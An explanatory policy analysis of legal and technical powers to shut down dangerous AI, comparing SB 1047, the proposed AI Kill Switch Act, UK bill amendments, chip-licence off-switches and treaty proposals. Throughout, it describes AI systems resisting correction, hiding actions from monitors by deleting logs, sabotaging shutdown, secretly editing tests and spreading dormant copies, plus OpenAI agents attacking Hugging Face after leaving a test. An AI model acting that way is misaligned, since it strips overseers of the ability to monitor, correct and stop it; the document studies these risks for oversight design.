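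Suppose a developer tells the police that one of its models is out of control and may kill someone within days. Neither statute specifies what the police should do, or ensures that they have the expertise or authority to act. They could ask the developer to turn the model off. If the developer refused, the state attorney general could bring a nuisance case, but the judge would decide it under ordinary law, not SB 53. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, whom Perez cites, warn that these laws may leave the information with state agencies that can't act on it.

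California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. SB 53, which followed a year later, mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report what goes wrong. These reports can still help in a shutdown by providing the sworn evidence a court needs or identifying the company a federal agency should call. The public learns much less, since both states exempt the reports from their open-records laws and publish only annual summaries.

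### Was legal authority what was missing?

Perez's study of past incidents gives some idea of how much these gaps matter. He took 1,400 reports of harm from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify each one independently. Removing 187 reports in which AI was only incidental left 1,213. The study counted a stop only if it interrupted the harmful system, so withdrawing a product after the harm was over didn't count.

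Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80 percent. The other 241 stops came from several sources:

- Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after it began posting racist messages.
- Government agencies ordered 58 stops, including the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX.
- Courts ordered 41.
- Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems.
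- Built-in technical stops, the nearest thing to a kill switch, worked in 32.

Platforms and cloud providers, the companies in the middle of the chain, made 34 cut-offs, about 14 percent of all the stops. The AI laws in the survey neither require such cut-offs nor set conditions for them.

The models also classified each incident without a stop by whether someone could have stopped the system. In 340 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible only in principle. Usually the technology existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or make someone else use it. In the rest, someone would have had to build the technology first.

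| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Harm from false or misleading information | 236 | 50 |
| Harm to society, such as discrimination | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems acting on their own, whatever the harm | 5 | 30 |

The last two rows reverse the overall result. When a system acted on its own or caused physical harm, people usually had no working way to stop it. Perez didn't plan this comparison before he started, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered prediction would be, but the difference is large.

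The share of gaps classed as legal depends heavily on how deepfakes are treated. Perez instructed the models to count harm from AI-generated content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, because the law mainly lacked a duty to take the content down and a way to enforce that duty across borders. He also acknowledged in the instructions that platforms can't reliably detect such content in advance, which is a technical gap. To test the rule, he reclassified 78 cases in which he had used it to settle a disagreement between the models, and the share of legal gaps fell from 80 to 68 percent.

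That test was too lenient, because the models had already used the rule in many other cases. Both models cited it in 249 of the 506 legal gaps, according to a text search of their explanations. If those 249 were counted as technical gaps instead, technology would be missing in 375 cases and legal authority in 257. That assumption is extreme, since many deepfake cases do involve a missing legal duty, but the result means the study doesn't firmly establish that the law is the main problem.

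The classifications are also rough. The two models agreed on what stopped a system in about 80 percent of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where they agreed and changed five. When he couldn't settle a disagreement any other way, he chose the answer that was worse for his argument, so the share of incidents with no stop could be as high as 86 percent.

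The database adds another bias because it contains only reported incidents, and journalists are unlikely to hear about an engineer who turned off a misbehaving system before it did any damage. The true share of dangerous systems that people stop is therefore probably higher than 20 percent, though nobody knows by how much.

The study has the least evidence on the kind of AI agent that might lead someone to shut down a data centre. In 30 cases, a system acted on its own and the technology to stop it was missing. Of these, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. Just two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022, and the other was xAI's chatbot Grok, which kept bringing up South African politics in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct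 it. The data come from a May 2026 copy of the database, so they don't include the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months later.

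## What would the proposed US and UK shutdown laws do?

Legislators in California, Washington and London have tried to create a shutdown power that existing law lacks. The American bills focus on the company that makes the model, while the British amendments focus on the data centre where it runs.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and every altered version of it, but only where the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to write down in advance what would lead it to carry out a full shutdown.

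SB 1047 would also have required companies that operated large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing to train a covered model. They would have had to be able to promptly shut down any machines that customer was using to train or run models. A cloud provider would therefore have needed its own means of shutdown, separate from the developer's. A colocation operator probably wouldn't have needed one, because its tenants operate the machines.

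Before a full shutdown, a developer would also have had to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could have ordered a shutdown, but the attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law, and a judge would then have decided what had to stop. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

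### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would let an official order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed days earlier. The attack gave the bill publicity but probably didn't influence its wording, because the text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI began to suspect its own agents.

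Lieu said on August 6 that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If it doesn't, the bill lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and someone will have to introduce it again.

#### Which companies it covers

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. A company must comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. That would cover the largest developers and perhaps a few cloud providers that sell access to other companies' models. A laboratory with an extremely powerful model but few paying customers would be exempt.

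Homeland Security could change these limits through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after. CISA would have to balance the cost to small businesses against the need to cover companies whose work affects national security, and consider how developers make their model weights available.

CISA would also have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't mention training, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to be able to halt a training run.

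The rules are due within 90 days, but CISA has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting down AI. Companies might therefore have to build the switch before they see the government's advice on how to use it.

The bill would also require CISA to consider a graduated system, though CISA could decide against it. Under this system, a company would start by slowing the model down, limiting its computing or disabling one of its abilities, and go further only if the danger justified it. The company might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

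#### What would trigger an order

The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of the following would count:

- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
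- The system hides an ability, intention or action from the software that monitors it or would shut it down.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over AI that "can cause catastrophic harm". In the bill, only the trigger about deaths and economic damage requires any harm. Another trigger, pursuing an unintended goal, would arguably cover a coding assistant that passed a test by secretly editing it. This breadth is useful because it lets the secretary act on warning signs before anyone is hurt. It also leaves a lot to the secretary's judgment, and the main limit is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the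 incident.

All four triggers exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the secretary had no power to act. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Limiting the exception to tests that affect nobody outside the company would avoid this problem.

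#### What happens after an order

Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither can veto it. Once the order is given, the company must preserve the model's weights and its *telemetry*, the records the system produces as it runs. It must also tell operators and users how the order may affect them, where practicable, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. CISA checks compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

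| Stage | Deadline | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Report of the incident | 15 days after the company learns of it | The company |
| Preserving records, notifying users, confirming the stop | As soon as practicable after the order | The company |
| Request for reconsideration | 48 hours after the order | The company; the order stays in force |
| Decision on the request | Five days after the request | The secretary; silence counts as a refusal |
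| Petition to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 60 days after the order | The company |
| Report to Congress | None given | The secretary |

The bill sets no restart conditions, and an order doesn't expire. A company that had fixed the problem would have to persuade the secretary or the court to lift the order. Only the company that received the order may appeal under the bill, so a hospital that depended on the model would have to find another legal route or wait.

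A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance to be heard. The limit for other violations is $2 million. The largest developers could afford to pay for a while, because any developer earning more than about $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in more than $20 million a day. The secretary can also refer the matter to the attorney general, who can ask a court for an order. A court order is probably the stronger threat, because managers who defy it can go to jail.

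### An incident in a rented building

Suppose a large developer keeps its own servers in one hall of a colocation building near Dallas. The model running there books appointments for several hospitals. On Monday morning an engineer finds that the model has been deleting entries from its activity logs.

Hiding actions from a monitor is one of the triggers, so this is a covered incident. The developer has 15 days by law to report it but calls CISA that afternoon. The secretary consults the two other officials and must choose a proportionate response. Suspending the hospitals' accounts might be enough if the deletions happened only there. CISA can't tell whether they did because the logs are unreliable, so the secretary orders the developer to stop the model altogether.

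The developer sends the shutdown command, and the model stops responding. The hospitals receive a notice and go back to booking appointments by phone. The developer keeps a copy of the weights and any remaining records, then confirms that it has obeyed the order. CISA wants to see the machines, and the developer, as the tenant, can probably take CISA's inspectors into the data hall. The building still has power, and the other tenants are unaffected.

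The process has worked so far because one covered company controls both the model and the servers. If the shutdown command fails because the model has altered the program that receives it, the developer can still send staff to unplug its machines. If the developer refuses, the secretary can't order the colocation operator to unplug them instead, because the operator doesn't run the model or offer it to anyone, and its income comes from rent. The attorney general would have to ask a court for that order.

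The bill would do even less in the Brown University scenario. The mid-sized firm running the agent earns far less than $500 million from AI, so it isn't covered. The developer is covered but can't stop the altered model. CISA might try to bring colocation operators under the bill by updating the definition of a covered entity. An operator would reply that Congress had allowed CISA to update a definition of AI companies, not to extend it to the companies that rent them data centre space.

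### The British amendments

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offered a more direct way to regulate data centre operators. The government introduced it in November 2025 to update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which set security rules for essential services such as energy and health. The bill adds data centres to the regulated sectors, generally those with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use.

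*Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have added "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres. Sobel is a Labour MP, and his eleven co-sponsors were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent. Control AI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also backed the amendment, according to Computer Weekly.

The clause allowed the government to make regulations giving the secretary of state the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system that a data centre makes available, in an emergency. It didn't create the power directly, so a government that didn't want the power could have chosen not to make the regulations.

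If the government did make the regulations, they would have to require data-centre operators to have the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown, keep a secure communication channel for the secretary of state, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a site could not restart until its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The clause doesn't specify who would decide whether an operator had met these conditions. The AI Kill Switch Act has no restart conditions.

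#### The emergency test

The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system, whether or not it was acting on its own, had caused or contributed to the compromise of a network or information system covered by the bill. They would also need reasonable grounds to believe that the compromise carried a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to people.

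The British test is wider than the American one in that it clearly covers a criminal who deliberately uses AI to attack the electricity grid, whereas the American bill concentrates on AI that does something its developer or operator didn't intend. But it is also narrower, because it would not cover a model that was hiding its abilities and had not yet compromised anything.

Sobel's definitions also contain a gap, because they cover only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. That excludes unreleased research models and the agent in the Brown scenario, which works for one firm. If that agent attacked British hospitals from a colocation building in London, there would probably be no "emergency" in Sobel's sense, and the secretary of state couldn't use the power.

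#### The version in the House of Lords

The House of Commons debated the bill on June 16, 2026, and passed it the same day without Sobel's clause. It rejected another amendment, on reducing reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version in the Lords. Their text, in the *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026), covers any AI system "operating from data centres", including the unreleased models and single-user agents that the earlier version missed. Under this version, the secretary of state could order a shutdown in the London example. But the power to stop an individual AI system still applies only to systems deployed on a substantial scale, so the order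 would have to be for the data centre. Officials could argue that the power to shut down a data centre includes shutting down only part of it, but the text doesn't make that clear.

The Lords version also places duties on "AI providers", meaning companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. Someone who failed to make the required preparations could go to prison for up to two years. Sobel's clause made that failure an offence but set no penalty.

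| Party | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's clause | Clement-Jones's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Had to be able to stop its models | Must be able to stop its models, and must do so if ordered | No duties unless it runs a data centre | Must prepare for a shutdown if it deploys AI widely in the UK |
| Small company that alters a licensed model | Usually exempt | Exempt | Exempt unless it runs a data centre | Probably exempt |
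| Cloud provider | Had to be able to stop large customers' machines | Covered if it earns enough from offering a covered model | Must prepare its data centres | Must prepare its data centres |
| Colocation operator | Probably exempt | Exempt | Must prepare its data centres | Must prepare its data centres |

#### Notice and the High Court

Both British versions require the secretary of state to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown order and to try to arrange a debate in each House. The American bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress.

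An operator could also go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. In Sobel's clause, this right covers only the enforcement powers, which let officials close premises or turn off systems themselves. An operator who wanted to challenge the original shutdown order would have to ask for ordinary judicial review.

Officials could use those enforcement powers when they reasonably believed that someone had committed the new offence or might be about to. The offence is failing to comply with the regulations on preparation. Under this wording, ignoring a shutdown order would be an offence only if the regulations required operators to obey such orders. Officials could also close the premises of an operator that had only failed to install the equipment, even when there was no emergency.

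The Lords version has an extra problem because it adds a subsection on prison terms without correcting a later cross-reference. As a result, the duty to give operators notice now refers to the prison terms instead of the enforcement powers. This is presumably a slip, and easy to fix.

The amendment was unlikely to pass in committee without the government's support. Peers considered the bill in a Grand Committee, which doesn't vote, so a single objection blocks an amendment. The committee met on September 1 and 3, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. On September 4, the amendments it still had to consider began at clause 37, so it had already passed the place after clause 29 where the new powers would have gone. Members can propose an amendment again at the next stage, when the whole House can vote on it.

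### The bill's own powers

The government's bill already lets the secretary of state give directions to regulated companies to protect national security. A company that disobeys can be fined up to £17 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister in charge of the bill in the Lords, proposed widening these powers.

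Clause 43 concerns risks to national security from the compromise of a system that a business relies on. With the minister's amendments, it could apply to any business that does something essential to the economy or daily life, or that supplies something without which such an activity might be disrupted. The secretary of state could require the business to change how it manages its systems, which might include turning one off.

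Clause 43 is easiest to use on the victims of an attack. If an agent in a London data centre broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital's system would be compromised, and the secretary of state could direct the hospital to disconnect it. It would be harder to use the clause against the data centre's operator, whose own systems might be working perfectly. A government lawyer could argue that hosting a hostile agent is itself a compromise, particularly if the agent had also broken into the operator's network.

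The minister also proposed *vendor-related directions*, which would let the secretary of state ban specified organisations from using a supplier's goods or services, or make them remove or disable a product. These directions could work as a kind of model withdrawal. If a model used by hospitals and water companies became dangerous, the government could tell them to stop using it, even if the developer and its servers were in the United States, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

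These directions have safeguards, but they aren't designed for emergencies that require action within minutes. The secretary of state must consider the direction necessary and proportionate, consult both the customer and the supplier where practicable, and allow a reasonable period for compliance. The secretary of state can skip the consultation if it would harm national security, and can also require the customer to keep a direction secret if that is necessary and proportionate for national security.

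The government would first have to make regulations specifying which organisations it may direct. Parliament would normally have to approve them before they are made. In an urgent case the government could make them immediately, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. It would be sensible to name the organisations well before an incident.

### Could someone else press the switch?

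A mandatory off-switch could become a target, because anyone who stole access to it could shut down a data centre and interrupt many businesses at once. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that, during the June debate, the MP who chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy complained about hidden switches in imported technology, citing hundreds of Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark that somebody could have disabled remotely. A badly designed shutdown control would create the same danger in British data centres, although he wasn't talking about Sobel's clause.

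Supporters can reply that neither proposal requires the government to have direct remote control over data centres. Under the American bill, the company keeps the controls, so an attacker who forged an order would still have to fool its staff. The British text requires a secure channel and the equipment needed to comply. A telephone line with caller verification, manual breakers and trained staff might be enough. The regulations should rule out direct remote control by the government, since it would add risk and save little time if staff were already on duty.

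Written evidence published by UK Parliament criticised the bill's framework for the safe shutdown of compromised AI as inadequate. Without a legal duty to test its shutdown procedure, an operator may discover in an emergency that the procedure doesn't work. The exercises in the amendments are aimed at that problem. They may be the most useful part of the proposals, and the government could require them without taking the power to order a shutdown.

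### What about AI running abroad?

Many of the models that British businesses use run on American servers, where a British shutdown order has little effect. Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net", but ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports the criticism that Britain also needs to reduce its reliance on foreign technology. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, gave MPs the example of the US government making Anthropic withdraw Fable from foreign users four days earlier. A British kill switch wouldn't have prevented the withdrawal or restored access.

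Sobel argued that having data centres in the UK at least allows the government to regulate them. That is a fair point if an AI agent is attacking British hospitals from a data centre in London and has no copies elsewhere. If the model is hosted in Virginia, a vendor-related direction would be more useful than the last-resort powers because it applies to the British customer.

The American bill has an advantage here because many leading developers are American. It allows investigations abroad where other laws permit them, but it would be hard to enforce against a foreign company with no American business. It also can't recall weights people have already downloaded. Lieu's case for acting now is that advanced "closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights private, are already breaking into other companies' systems. Those are the models a developer can stop, so the bill would be useful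 even if it did nothing about the rest.

### Who pays when a service stops?

A shutdown order could interrupt businesses that have done nothing wrong. In the Dallas example, the hospitals could book appointments by phone, but a hospital that had dismissed its booking staff would find that harder.

SB 1047 required developers to consider the risk that shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act would require CISA to consider the same risk when it writes its rules, along with graduated responses and backup systems. But the Act would guarantee customers only a notice, and only where practicable. It would give neither the developer nor its customers a right to compensation.

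The British amendments would give operators more financial protection, since the High Court could order compensation. But they don't require anyone to warn an operator's tenants, and shutting down a whole building would affect many more people than stopping one model. A supporter would answer that the emergency test requires a catastrophic risk, and that losing a booking system for a few days is acceptable if it prevents a catastrophe. That argument is persuasive only if officials have identified the danger correctly and chosen the right building to shut down.

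### Would officials know when to use it?

The secretary of homeland security would have to decide whether a model had hidden an "intention", which even AI researchers struggle to establish. Consulting the secretary of commerce could help, because the Commerce Department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. But the bill doesn't require anyone to consult the centre. Consulting Commerce also doesn't guarantee good technical judgment, since the department issued the disputed order against Fable.

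In Britain, the last-resort amendments don't require the secretary of state to consult any technical body before ordering a shutdown. Other amendments would have given the government's AI Security Institute a larger role. Under one in the Commons, the institute would have received technical information about AI incidents within 72 hours, and Clement-Jones proposed giving it powers of inspection and enforcement. Kidron wanted to require the institute's approval before certain AI products were released. Their makers would have had to show that the products could not evade human oversight or resist shutdown. Probably no one could prove this about a leading model with current testing methods.

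Supporters can argue that an official doesn't need to understand why a model is misbehaving in order to stop it. If a hospital's computers are failing and the attack is coming from one rack, that may be enough evidence to act. A mistaken order would also do limited harm if it ended quickly. Orders under the American bill have no expiry date, which weakens that argument. A short default limit, such as 72 hours, would let the secretary act on incomplete evidence but require a technical assessment before any extension.

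## Who would control off-switches built into chips or agreed by treaty?

A shutdown law works only if an official gives an order and a company obeys it. Some researchers instead propose building AI chips that stop unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. Whoever renews that permission could halt chips anywhere in the world by withholding it.

### How a chip licence works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, inside each AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as routing data, and performs it only while it has a licence. The cycle has five steps:

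1. *Request.* The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner would probably pass to the authoriser, the party with the power to approve its use.
2. *Issue.* The authoriser uses a secret digital key to sign a licence for that number.
3. *Renewal.* The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds to its allowance of operations. A licence fits only one number, so the owner can't use it twice.
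4. *Expiry.* Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops, and the chip can no longer work properly.
5. *Restart.* A new licence restores the allowance. A chip that has lost power also starts again from zero and needs a new licence.

Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal might never reach a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. A missing licence disables the chip wherever it is.

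The drawback is that a chip keeps running until it has used up its allowance. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network link doesn't interrupt legitimate work. An authoriser who discovered a dangerous agent on Monday might therefore have to wait until Wednesday for the chips to stop. Licences are better suited to disabling stolen chips or enforcing a long pause in training than to stopping an agent that is attacking a hospital.

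No official could consider each renewal. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, or 2 billion licences a day. Software would have to issue the licences, and people would decide when it should stop issuing them. A fault in that software could halt every chip it served.

A refusal would stop only the AI chips. Ordinary servers and storage in the same building would keep running.

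*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate device, the flexHEG. It seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what the chip does. The second processor could check licences and also enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. It might need a software update about every three months, and would block the chip if none arrived.

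*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds a mechanism that permanently disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the rest of the device so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The key-holders could then suspend a chip but not permanently disable it.

### What exists already

Some of this technology is in commercial use. Intel has sold Xeon server processors with extra features that customers could pay to activate later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a precedent for chip licences. The precedent is limited because Intel was selling extra features and did not threaten to turn the processor off.

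*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimated that existing AI chips could support a basic licence within a year through changes to their firmware, the software built into the hardware. The chips would need certain security features, which Nvidia's H100 appeared to have. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate this firmware version as easy to introduce but weak against tampering.

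The stronger versions exist only as designs. Petrie's security blocks would have to go into a future generation of chips, with the chip makers' help, and Petrie and colleagues expect that a highly secure flexHEG could take several years to develop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives chip-based controls the lowest of its three readiness grades, reserved for ideas without a functional prototype.

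American legislators have focused more on locating chips than on turning them off. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

### Who would hold the key?

Petrie doesn't choose an authoriser, though he suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement. There are at least four candidates:

| Key-holder | Main advantage | Main danger |
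|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | It knows the chips and already supplies their software | Its own government can tell it whom to cut off |
| One government | It can act quickly and under its own laws | It can use the switch against rivals or critics |
| Several governments jointly | None of them can act alone | They may disagree, or allies may vote together |
| An international body | It can apply one set of rules and employ its own inspectors | It has only the powers and money that governments give it |

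The first two may amount to the same thing in a crisis, because the US government could put the same pressure on an American chip maker as it put on Anthropic in June 2026.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers requiring a licence from the government of the country where the chip is used. It warns that this would give the government much more power over individual users. A narrower control would let a chip work only near an approved server. The government could then decide where people may use AI chips, but it couldn't single out one owner's chips among others in the same place.

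### Three votes out of five

Suppose five governments share control of the off-switch, and any three of them can order a shutdown. Two governments can't order one over a grudge, but they also can't stop a dangerous system if the other three are unreachable, undecided or opposed.

Requiring more votes makes abuse harder but delay more likely. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that governments act independently. Each government has a 10 percent chance of supporting a wrongful shutdown and, in a real emergency, a 20 percent chance of failing to answer in time.

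| Votes needed to stop | Absentees who can block a stop | Chance that a wrongful shutdown passes | Chance that a justified shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 67% |

Three of five looks like a reasonable compromise here, but real governments don't act independently. If two of the five are close allies that always vote together, they need to persuade only one other government.

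The result also depends on how a government's failure to answer is counted. In the table, it is in effect a vote to keep the chips running. If the chips instead needed three signatures for every renewal, it would be a vote to stop, and the 6 percent chance that three governments are out of reach would become the chance of shutting everything down by accident. Longer licences would reduce that risk but make an emergency stop slower.

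Aarne and Petrie suggest the other extreme, where a signature from any one of the major states would keep a chip running, so it would stop only if all of them refused to sign. This protects owners well, but a single government could keep a dangerous system running by continuing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie first propose that every approving state or bloc must sign any new set of rules for a flexHEG, and that the rules expire after perhaps three months. Because chips would lock if the rules expired, one state could threaten to withhold its signature, so they would let a majority extend the existing rules. A new restriction would still need the agreement of every approver, including the one least worried about the danger. If there were only three approvers, two of them could still extort concessions from the third.

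Some states might want a veto. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country falling behind in AI could use one to make leading countries slow down or share their technology.

### Who would decide under a treaty?

Perez reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Al Ramiah and colleagues had already proposed a mechanism called the Compute Pause Button. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt.

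The Pause Button would block training runs above a set amount of computation, so it targets models that nobody has trained yet. A national regulator or treaty body would set the limit and issue chip licences, and a panel of experts would revise the limit as training became more efficient. Licence renewals could be automatic in normal times, but the authority would refuse them if, for example, somebody moved the chips to a prohibited country.

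Al Ramiah and colleagues would leave verification to inspectors from an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors would compare a register of chips with factory output, shipping documents and the machines in data centres. If the body had no power over governments, it would report violations and leave national regulators to act.

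Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list the technical measures that a halt would need. They give their highest readiness grade to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting how a data centre uses its machines. A treaty could therefore begin with inspectors and ordinary power switches, without waiting for new chips.

Their appendix on emergency shutdown covers a data centre that is running a rogue AI or that a criminal is using for a large cyberattack. It recommends four kinds of preparation:

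- ways to find the hardware on which the AI is running;
- identity checks at cloud, financial and online-work services, to make it harder for the AI to spread;
- last-resort measures, such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid;
- fail-safes in systems such as stock markets and power grids, so that one failure doesn't cause others.

Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" if the AI is only in data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. They leave the decision to unspecified "authorities" and don't say what evidence those authorities would need or when the machines could restart.

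*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes one condition for restarting, which is to eliminate the threat before relaxing any containment. Otherwise the AI may begin again. Elimination would be hard to prove, since the paper also warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices.

### What happens to a country that refuses?

Al Ramiah and colleagues would punish violations mainly through trade. Governments could deny export licences, impose sanctions, and cut off the supply of chip-making machines, design software and firmware updates. These penalties could work against a country that needs new chips, but much less well against one that already has enough.

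*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a harsher plan, according to Barnett and colleagues' summary, in which states would deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening sabotage. Gruetzemacher notes that dealing with an AI that has spread across borders will require either coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the right response to a suspected treaty violation as an open research question, so a country considering joining can't yet know what response it would be agreeing to.

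Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival powers would keep to an agreement. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and winning an AI race a value of 1.5. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, and an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If *p* is the chance that the first country to break the agreement goes on to win, breaking it is worth:

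1.5 × 0.9 × *p*

This is less than 1 as long as *p* is below about 74 percent. Monitoring that detects cheating early should keep *p* low, because the other side can start racing too. But if winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls to 56 percent, which a country with a small head start might expect to reach. The model also assumes that defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic and may make cheating look less attractive than it is.

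An agreement may become harder to keep over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that as computing power grows during a pause, a country that cheats can catch up sooner with the most advanced AI developed before the pause, which leaves the others less time to respond. In Gan's main example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but all are far shorter than the halt proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which could last decades. That proposal also acknowledges that secret facilities might undermine it.

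### Foreign switches and national sovereignty

The June 2026 directive took away a service that foreigners were renting. A country that imported licensed chips would also depend on someone else's signature to run computers it had bought.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors, and days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches.

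Aarne and Petrie reply that the controls should cover only specialised AI chips, not personal devices, and that disabling anyone's chips should require agreement among major states. They would also like every chip to allow a basic level of computing that nobody could take away, though they expect this to be very hard to build into early versions. Smaller countries could share a vote as a bloc, which is better than having no vote, but the bloc could still lose under a majority rule.

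A buyer would also have to trust that the manufacturer hadn't added a secret switch of its own. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each supply one of two processors, and that the chip run only if both authorised it. Inspectors could also check a random sample of finished devices. Examining 1 in every 1,000 would give them a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered device if there were 1,000, and a 95 percent chance if there were 3,000.

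Another option is an agreement that leaves out the switch and uses the chips only to prove what their owners are doing. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be more stable, because a country that caught another cheating could respond immediately, without first having to free its own chips from the switch. Foreign governments would have no direct power to turn anything off, so anyone who wanted a shutdown would have to rely on the host country.

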